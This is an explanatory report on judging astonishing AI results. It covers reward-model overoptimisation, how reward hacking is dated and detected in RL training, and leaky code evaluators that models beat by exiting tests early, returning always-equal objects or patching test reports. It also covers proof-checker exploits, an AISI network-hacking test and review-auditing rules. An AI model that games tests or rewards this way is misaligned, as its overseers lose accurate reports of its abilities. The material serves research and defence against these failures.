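Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain was close to *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), which also rises and then falls.

The smaller model's score does not show where quality peaks. It rises roughly in proportion to *d*, so in the example it would be about 58% higher with 60,000 answers than with 147, although quality is a third lower. The level at which quality peaks also varies with the reward model's size and training data, so an operator would need some gold scores to locate it.

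The gap between the two scores also needs careful interpretation, because it opens from the start, while quality is still improving. Selecting answers by the smaller model's ratings always partly favours those it overrates. A falling gold score is a clearer warning that optimisation has gone too far. Independent, normally distributed errors alone could not cause that fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the selection of answers unlike those in the smaller model's training data, for which its ratings are less reliable. Heavy-tailed errors could also weaken the effect of selection.

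These curves are averages over many questions, and single answers behave much less regularly. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the smaller model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the smaller model's top choice was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Of 30,000, its top choice described a pothole, which scored 0.95 with the smaller model and 0.55 with the gold model, the highest of the three on both. The gold score is also only a model's estimate, and here it was higher for the pothole than for the sponge, which is the usual answer to the riddle.

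Later studies found similar limits under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes training methods with no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a peak in quality is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

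Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If developers have *M* comparisons between pairs of answers and limit *d*² to an average of *K*, the expected gain in true quality cannot exceed

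*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, the data set the limit, and stronger selection cannot raise it.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed √(ln *M*), which grows by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, ln *M* fitted almost as well. The result suggests setting a limit on optimisation in advance, based on how much data the reward model was trained on, rather than waiting for a suspiciously high score. The exact limit is hard to calculate because *p* is a simplification that developers cannot easily measure.

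### Dating the start of reward hacking

For open-ended tasks such as health advice, developers can have a language model score each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in this kind of scoring. One judge scored the answer normally, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise of its own quality. The researchers could then track the full reward separately from the first judge's clean score while training a 4-billion-parameter model.

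The experiments tested four features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Exploiting the bonus harmed the model's abilities. Its score on a health test rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with clean training, but fell to 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise.

To date the start of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues combined two measurements:

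- the average gap between the reward and the clean score;
- the share of answers with a reward of at least 0.99 that contained the planted feature.

They smoothed the gap and the share over five training steps and took the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave 12 possible dates, and chose the most common. Hacking began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. In five of the six runs, the 12 dates lay within 46 steps of each other. In the sixth, where the judge rewarded a particular three-part layout, the change was gradual and the dates spanned 142 steps.

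The researchers then tested whether detectors could find these dates without the clean score. Most detectors received the training log, which contained the tasks, the rubrics, the model's answers and the total reward. The most accurate was an AI agent that compared early answers with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often it appeared and searched for the step where it became common. Its errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them from the run with the gradual change. General-purpose coding agents given the same log had total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

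A simpler monitor read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 fixed points in training. It detected hacking in only three of the six runs, with a total error of 217 steps in those three. When the researchers also showed it the rewards, it again detected hacking in three runs, but the total error rose to 300 steps.

The level of the reward therefore did not help this monitor, while comparing answers over time worked well. The most accurate agent also saw the rewards and checked high-scoring answers as part of its search, so the experiment does not show that scores are useless. It also did not test a simple alarm for sudden rises in the reward. All six runs in the comparison contained reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues left out the two in which the model had not learned the shortcut, so the false alarm rates of all these detectors are unknown.

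### Leaky and strict scoring of code

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, made a similar comparison for programming. They trained four open models on programming problems and rewarded solutions that passed a "leaky" evaluator, which ran the tests with a common tool that also loads files written by the model. A program could pass without solving the problem by stopping the tests early with a signal of success, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or by adding a file that changes failures to passes in the report. A "strict" evaluator blocked all three tricks by running each solution separately and comparing its outputs as text. The researchers used it only to check the results, not to train the models.

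In one part of the experiment, the instructions described the tricks. The leaky pass rate rose during training, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. The leaky pass rate alone would have looked like normal learning. Telling the models not to use the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

Hu and colleagues count a confirmed hack only when a solution passes the leaky evaluator, fails the strict one and contains a known trick. They require both the disagreement between evaluators and the trick because the strict evaluator might reject a solution for an unrelated reason, and the code containing the trick may never run.

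The strict score was not always a true measure of ability either. In another part of the experiment, the models learned about the testing software from documents during earlier training, and the instructions did not mention reward hacking. The two Qwen models then passed some strict tests, mainly by storing answers to the test cases. Both evaluators used the same cases, so the strict evaluator could not detect this. A second score is a better check if it uses different questions as well as different software.

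A high score can still be enough to justify review when honest work never comes close to it. *hacktrace* (2026) lists 20 training runs of a code-writing model under two settings. Nine ended in reward hacking, with visible pass rates from 68% to 100%, but in seven of them the pass rate on all the tests was only about 2%. Eight runs remained honest, with visible pass rates from 8% to 55%, and the other three collapsed and passed nothing. A threshold of 60% would have separated the hacking runs from all the others. But an operator would have needed to know in advance that honest training could not reach 60%, and a more capable model might exceed it without cheating.

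### Forecasting reward hacking before training

Developers may be able to predict when reward hacking will start, and so know when to watch a training run most closely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts cheat. The researchers recorded 325 training runs of small coding models in environments with known loopholes. Models that cheated more often before training did not always reach this point sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times.

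The simulator tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem correctly, cheat or do something else. It learns from earlier training runs how each batch of attempts changes these probabilities, then simulates a new training plan many times. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of cheating in 4-billion-parameter models with an average error of 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five actual runs of each new plan. The method needs a reliable way to recognise cheating in the earlier runs, so it cannot forecast a kind that nobody has identified.

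Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign of reward hacking in the model's knowledge of how it was scored. They measured how well the model could judge whether an answer was correct, predict whether the scorer would accept it, and reason about cases where the scorer's verdict differed from the answer's correctness. This measure predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would become, even while visible hacking was still rare.

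## Astonishing AI results that survived checking

Many of the high scores in those experiments were false because researchers had planted loopholes or made honest success impossible. In ordinary use, an astonishing result may just mean that the system has become much better. Three results from late 2026 would have looked implausible a year earlier, but their main claims survived checking.

Like the retrospective cases from science, these three cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because they are well known partly for having held up. They are more useful for showing which checks can settle a surprising claim and what resources those checks require.

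### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. One presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. OpenAI estimates that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

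An episode in 2025 gave good reason to doubt the 722 manuscripts. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had only found existing papers that contained the solutions. A website listed the problems as open because its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of those papers.

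OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Five weeks later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, counted only three withdrawals. If those were the only faulty manuscripts, a reviewer who read all 722 because the collection seemed too good to be true would have found a fault in 0.4% of them. The real share may be higher, because many of the manuscripts had not yet been systematically checked in mid-November.

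None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. This is weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because more than half of the collection had no such code and a single error caused all three withdrawals. A better reason to trust a proof that Lean has accepted is that Lean checks each step.

### What a proof checker establishes

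Mathematicians mostly rely on each other's checking, since no one can personally verify every result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, an author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describes the central idea that a small trusted program, which Lean's developers call the kernel, checks proofs that nobody needs to trust. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, so a wrong sign would normally make a step fail. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and no matter how unlikely the theorem seemed.

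However, Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, so a person must confirm that this statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. A version of the theorem written for all natural numbers is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it.

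A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's equation.

The formal statement can also cover less than the paper. OpenAI supplied Lean code with about 45% of the manuscripts. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For Lech's conjecture, the code proves a corollary from the paper instead. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and it warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. But a reader who knew only that a manuscript came with checked code could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

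An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but the job is much bigger when a theorem depends on many new definitions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its definitions take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups in the list. The strongest evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

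Once a formal proof exists, checking it can take very little computation. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one checker can check all of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Very large proofs need more computing resources. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. Xena's author tried to check it on a machine that ran out of memory, then succeeded on a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

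AI systems can now also do much of the work of writing formal proofs, which was once a major obstacle. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Kevin Buzzard, who introduced the post, suspects he would not have believed this in 2024.

The checker itself can contain bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported bugs of a kind that can let a checker accept a false theorem. Some people worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead, a form of reward hacking. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to.

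Lean now includes four additional checkers, so users can check a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share the same bug. One of them, con-leche, which Breitner developed with Claude, comes with a proof that its method never accepts a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

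A proof checker such as Lean would not have prevented the mistake about the Erdős problems. The solutions that GPT-5 found could all have been correct, and Lean does not check whether a proof is new. That requires a search of the literature or an expert who knows the field.

### A perfect score on AISI's hardest network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a perfect score from a test with a known fault. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, and an AI agent must take control of part of it without human help. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but not in this one. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

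Past results gave little reason to expect GPT-6.2 Astra to beat AISI's Zero Energy test so quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model got through even a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

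Anyone who suspected a fault in the test would have been right, because a configuration mistake had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Repeating the test would not have exposed the mistake, since the models would have had the same advantage in every run.

AISI kept the result. The extra access put the models in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network, so their success does not show that they could have broken in from outside. But they still had no login credentials and had to find the rest of the route themselves. AISI concluded that the models could compromise a better-defended network without human help, and that their abilities had advanced rapidly since April.

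The failures of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, support that conclusion. It probably had the same extra access, and if so, the access alone was not enough for success. AISI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so its failures do not show a fixed limit on its abilities.

The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking. Nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection in a real company. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports its view that a larger budget or better supporting software could improve performance. However, the configuration mistake makes the result overstate the models' ability, so it is a floor only for attackers who already have a foothold.

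The runs were cheap. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the 23 successes cost very roughly $7,000, excluding the staff time needed to examine the runs and the network. In the next version, AISI will separately test an attacker outside the network and one with a foothold in it, which should settle the question that the mistake left open.

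### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Anthropic's result from October 2026 solved a historical puzzle about ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. In 2000, the American standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects the method relies on. A number called a seed determines part of each curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some cryptographers suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put such a weakness into another standard.

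According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves from a joke phrase. Nobody could find the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the story. In under 30 minutes, the model worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

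Anyone with a computer could test this answer, and Valsorda (2026) confirmed it by writing his own program to follow the proposed method, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. A year earlier, the answer would have been easy to dismiss, because it took half an hour to find after people had searched for years without success, and it contradicted the only recollection anyone had to go on.

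A chance match is practically impossible. Each seed is 20 bytes long, so there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds. The clock times fall in 1997 and 1998, which contain about 63 million seconds. Even if someone tried a million outputs of the generator for each of those seconds, the probability of matching a given seed by chance would be about 4 × 10⁻³⁵.

Anthropic's team claimed the bounty early on 15 October, and Valsorda published his confirmation less than two days later. The method produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find the rule that excluded the others. Even so, he thinks the result strengthens confidence in the curves.

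### Expectations that go out of date

All three results seemed implausible because earlier AI systems, or people, had not managed anything similar. That comparison soon goes out of date when systems improve quickly. In early 2025, no model could solve AISI's expert-level exercises, so a rule that sent any run that solved one to human review would have been reasonable. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, so the same rule would have sent most of its runs to review. A perfect score also becomes weaker evidence of a fault as systems improve.

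Updating expectations often helps only partly, because the newest model has no track record yet. According to Thesis9, AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but a model still beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

Expectations based on logic or physics, if correct, do not become outdated in this way. A more capable model still cannot construct a valid proof of a false theorem from true axioms, or make a chip run faster than its hardware allows. Progress in AI also does not make a wrong method any more likely to reproduce a 20-byte seed by chance. People can still get such limits wrong, by formalising the wrong statement or miscalculating the speed of a chip.

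Many tests have no limit of this kind. An honest perfect score on Zero Energy is logically and physically possible, so the score alone could not reveal the extra access. Finding it required looking at how the network was set up.

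## Comparing rules for choosing what to review

Few operators have time to examine every surprising result as closely as AISI examined its network, and reviewing one output leaves less time for others. To compare review rules, an operator first has to estimate the value of a single review.

### The value of a single review

A review pays for itself if

*p* × *L* × *d* > cost of the review

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss if the error passes, and *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it. The usual formula for a confidence threshold assumes that *d* is 1. With the earlier costs of $2 a review and $40 an error, it sends every output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong to review. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the chance has to exceed 10%.

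Real reviewers can do worse than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. At a 29% detection rate, a $2 review is worth its cost only if the output has more than a 17% chance of being wrong. Larger errors probably also do more damage, so *L* and *d* may rise together in this kind of work.

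The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they replace a right output with a wrong one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a program that told true statements from lies with 69% accuracy. When people could adjust or overrule its judgments, accuracy fell to about chance. The risk is greatest where reviewers are less accurate than the system. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini outscored untrained people by about 19 percentage points on average across 1,886 questions, on subjects ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception.

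If the harm from an error (*L*) and the chance that a reviewer catches it (*d*) are the same for every output, an operator with a limited budget should review the outputs most likely to be wrong (those with the highest *p*). When less confident outputs are more likely to be wrong, this is the ordinary uncertainty trigger. Reviewing the most confident outputs makes sense only if they are more likely to be wrong, their errors do more harm, or reviewers catch more of those errors.

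### Break-even factors

In Huang and colleagues' data, 25% of Mistral-7B's answers at 0.95 confidence or above were wrong after post-training, compared with 69% of the rest. Reviewing an answer from the confident group is therefore worth more on average than reviewing one of the others only if *L* × *d* is at least 2.8 times as high for confident errors. For the base model, the factor is about 14. The table gives the factors for all five pairs of models that Huang and colleagues tested.

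| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 18 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 14 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 | 3.3 |

The case for reviewing confident answers is much better after post-training, but still not strong. The figure of 2.8 is also uncertain, because the paper's other set of counts for Mistral-7B gives a factor of nearly 6.

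Suppose a company labels its low-confidence answers as doubtful, and customers look up two-thirds of those answers before acting on them but never look up confident ones. An error that reaches customers then does three times as much damage on average when the answer is confident.

These factors compare group averages, which hide how cases near the threshold differ from the rest. The group below 0.95 includes answers that the model was barely more likely to give than several alternatives. In the group above 0.95, there are more errors in the least confident fifth than in the rest. Suppose an operator already reviews everything below 0.95 and can review 1,000 more answers. Choosing them from just above the threshold would find about 380 errors, while spreading them over the more confident answers would find about 220. The second choice is better only if the errors it finds are at least about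 1.7 times as harmful. For most operators, a slightly higher threshold is the first thing to try.

The break-even factor matters only when reviews are scarce. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, a perfect reviewer saves about $10 on each confident answer from the post-trained Mistral-7B, so the operator should review all of its answers. Reviewing a confident answer from the base model saves about $1.57, which is less than the review costs.

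### How people treat confident answers

If people trust confident answers more, confident errors do more damage once they reach users, because fewer users check them (*L* goes up). But the same trust may also make reviewers miss more of these errors (*d* goes down).

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how far people trust strongly worded answers. They gave hard geography questions to bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw only the opening of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On average, people relied on 65% of the strongly worded openings, with rates of 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

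Rathi and colleagues multiply this rate by the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o in English, 66% × 11% gives a 7.5% chance that a person relies on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain. In Japanese the figure is about 12%. These are rough forecasts, because the error rates come from a different set of questions. The participants also never saw the answers, so the experiment measures trust in the wording, not how many errors a reviewer would catch.

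*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) provides more direct evidence about *d*. It compared AI advice with accurate, overstated and understated confidence. Overstated confidence led people to follow more of the advice, both correct and wrong. Following more wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their decisions by about twice as much as following more correct advice improved it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt slightly surer of their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high (about 5.9 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale).

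Loconte and colleagues found the opposite in lie detection. They showed 373 people statements with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further people's own answers were from it, especially when the verdict was that the writer was lying. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to make accusations and overrate their own ability to spot lies. Part of the effect may come from the −50 to 50 scale, since a person who always gives moderate answers will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one.

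People therefore don't always defer to confidence, and an operator cannot assume a fixed value of *d*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It also warns that people can overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. If only uncertain outputs go to review, users may assume that an unflagged answer is safe.

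If trust doubles the loss from a confident error but lowers the chance that a reviewer catches it from 60% to 40%, *L* × *d* is only 1.3 times as high for confident errors as for others, well below the 2.8 needed for Mistral-7B. Hiding the confidence score from the reviewer would raise the ratio to 2 if it kept detection at 60%. This takes no extra resources, although a strongly worded answer would still reveal how certain the system seems.

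### Searching for confident errors

Several teams have deliberately searched for confident errors. For *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a hate speech classifier or an adult content classifier would get wrong. Workers earned up to 50 cents per error, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence.

The adult-content classifier had mislabeled more than 25% of the pages that paid workers submitted, and the hate-speech classifier had mislabeled 27%. When the researchers instead drew equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence, people found errors in 16% and 9% of them, respectively. The classifier had been fully confident when it made a quarter of the errors that the workers found. Many of these errors also had something in common, which suggests that the workers had found whole areas where the classifier failed.

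However, the workers could search the entire web, while an operator has to choose among outputs the system has already produced. Attenberg and colleagues also point out that the comparison method would have found more errors by drawing more pages from the low-confidence bands. It would have found the most by drawing only from those bands. The researchers wanted confident errors, even though reviewers would find fewer per check, because such errors can be severe and go unnoticed.

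Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for confident errors. Their example is a classifier whose training pictures include black dogs but no white ones, and white and brown cats but no black ones. It learns to tell dogs from cats by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. The method groups cases with similar features and confidence, then asks a person to check cases from different groups. It returns more often to groups where the person has found errors, but still tries the others occasionally. On these pictures, it soon concentrated on white and brown dogs and chose few white cats.

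On the picture data, this search did better than checking at random or starting with the least certain cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues had removed whole groups from the training data, which favoured the search by making the errors cluster. But confident errors in language models can cluster too. Huang and colleagues found that they were most common on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. An operator could use a subject's obscurity to choose which confident answers to review.

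A search that keeps returning to the same group finds many similar errors. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, wanted a more varied set, so they scored each search by how well the errors it found "covered" the remaining cases. The score multiplies the classifier's confidence in each case by the case's similarity to the nearest known error, then adds up the results. They reported that a search designed for this score beat both Lakkaraju and colleagues' method and the least-certain-first rule on four datasets.

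Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, got the opposite result for the simplest rule, which checks the least certain cases first. This rule consistently got a higher coverage score than the method built to maximise that score. They repeated each search on 1,000 random samples from the same four collections, with 1,000 cases per sample and 100 checks per search. All searches covered only cases with confidence above 0.65, so the simple rule started just above that level. It found more errors in total, and many of them raised its coverage score because they resembled high-confidence cases, even if the classifier was not highly confident in the errors themselves.

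### A different reward for confident errors

Maurer and Bennette therefore proposed rewarding each error according to its own confidence *c*:

*r*(*c*) = log(1 / (1 − *c*))

If the classifier is well calibrated, a reviewer must check about 1 / (1 − *c*) answers at confidence *c* to find one error, which is 10 checks at 90% confidence and 100 at 99%. The logarithm limits the reward for very rare errors. With natural logarithms, an error at 90% scores 2.3 and one at 99% scores 4.6, which is twice as much for ten times as many checks. The full score also subtracts the average distance from each case to the nearest known error, which encourages reviewers to search across different kinds of cases.

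Even this reward does not by itself favour looking at the top. For a calibrated classifier, the average reward per check is

(1 − *c*) × log(1 / (1 − *c*))

which is 0.37 at 65% confidence, 0.23 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%. Within the range these studies searched, the least certain cases are still the best place to look. For checks at 99% to earn as much as checks at 65%, the classifier would have to get about 8% of its answers at 99% wrong instead of 1%. The search moves upwards only if it finds that the classifier is much more overconfident there.

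This happened in two of the four data sets. To compare methods, Maurer and Bennette divided the number of errors each search found by the number expected from the confidence scores. Their method did about as well as the others on two collections of film reviews and summaries, where the classifiers were most overconfident at fairly low confidence. It usually did better on Amazon reviews and on pictures of cats and dogs, where the classifiers were more overconfident at higher confidence levels. On the pictures, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of the least-certain-first rule.

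But a search can have a high ratio and still find few errors. In the invented system of 1,000 answers used earlier to explain calibration, the top confidence bin had 60 errors where its average confidence implied 20, a ratio of 3. The lowest bin had 46 where its confidence implied 45, a ratio of about 1. A reviewer would find errors in 15% of the answers in the top bin and 46% of those in the lowest. Maurer and Bennette's ratio is useful for learning where to correct a system's confidence, but the yield is a better guide for an operator who wants to stop as many errors as possible.

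In a later paper, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) measured how much they had to alter each image before a classifier changed its answer. They then checked the images that needed unusually small changes given the classifier's confidence. This search found errors more often than the confidence scores implied, even though the researchers had calibrated the classifiers beforehand. The method needs more than confidence scores, because the operator has to query the classifier many times for each image.

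### The argument for random audits

If people check only uncertain outputs, nobody measures the error rate of the rest. Confidence scores can't replace that measurement, because the system may have become overconfident since the operator last tested it. Checking a random sample of the accepted outputs can reveal this overconfidence. A random check is therefore worth more than *p* × *L* × *d*, because besides possibly catching an error, it helps the operator decide where to send later reviews.

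The sample doesn't have to be very large. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, uses a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to calculate the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a sample. If reviewers check *n* outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper bound *r* is the solution of

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs, *r*, the upper bound on the error rate, is 0.99%. If they find one, the bound rises to 1.6%. At $2 a review, the operator pays $600 to learn that the true error rate is very unlikely to exceed about 1%. The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that later outputs resemble it, and that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the bound after 300 clean checks is about 2%.

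Shen applied the method to the stated confidence of 11 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered two sets of questions, and Shen used 200 graded answers from each set to choose a threshold. With this method, Shen could approve a threshold for an error rate of at most 20% in only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and in none for 10%. One reason is that the models nearly always stated high confidence. Shen also found that a threshold chosen on one set of questions could not safely be used on the other, so each kind of task needs its own audit.

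Random audits often miss rare errors. If one accepted output in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing no errors. Attenberg and colleagues calculate that if hate speech appears on 0.1% of web pages and a classifier misses 5% of those pages, people would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one miss. Where a single rare error could be disastrous, paying people to look for failures is a better use of money than a larger random sample.

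### Selective auditing

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, October 2026) combines an uncertainty trigger with random checks of a share *γ* of the outputs above the trigger's threshold. The operator also chooses *α*, the share of all errors that may go unreviewed, which differs from the error rate among accepted outputs. With *α* at 10%, 100 of a system's 1,000 errors may go unreviewed, however many correct outputs it produces.

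The threshold moves only when the auditor finds an error:

- After an error below the threshold, it falls by *η* × *α*.
- After an error in a random check above it, it rises by *η* × (1 − *γ* − *α*) / *γ*.

*η* sets the size of the steps. With *α* = 10%, *γ* = 5% and *η* = 0.01, each step either lowers the threshold by 0.001 or raises it by 0.17. The upward step is 170 times as large because a random check finds only one in 20 of the errors above the threshold, so each error it finds represents about 19 others that it missed.

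Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape stays within

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*

of *α*, where *n* is the expected total number of errors. This holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated or the system changes over time. With the values above, the margin is 2 percentage points after 6,000 errors. After 100 errors, the formula gives more than 100 points and guarantees nothing. For systems that make few errors, the paper offers a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all outputs. Its margin would be 0.12 points after 100,000 outputs.

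The paper also describes a more complex method that aims to meet the target with as few reviews as possible. If outputs can arrive in any order, including the worst one, the largest share that any threshold rule can be sure of leaving unreviewed is

*α* + (1 − *α*) × *s*

where *s* is the share of outputs in the part of the confidence range above every error. If *α* is 10% and *s* is 40%, the operator can skip 46% of the reviews. But if some errors have the highest possible confidence, *s* is zero and the guaranteed saving is only 10%, the same as from picking outputs at random. Confident errors therefore remove the guaranteed benefit of looking at confidence at all. When the mix of outputs is stable, the method can save more.

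In one test, GPT-5.4 judged each of 7,040 responses to unsafe requests eight times, and the share of "safe" votes served as the confidence score. All the methods came close to the target share of escaped errors and needed fewer reviews than random auditing. Responses that people considered unsafe had an average score of only 0.05, so few of the errors were confident ones. On a second set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three methods let slightly more errors escape than the target allowed.

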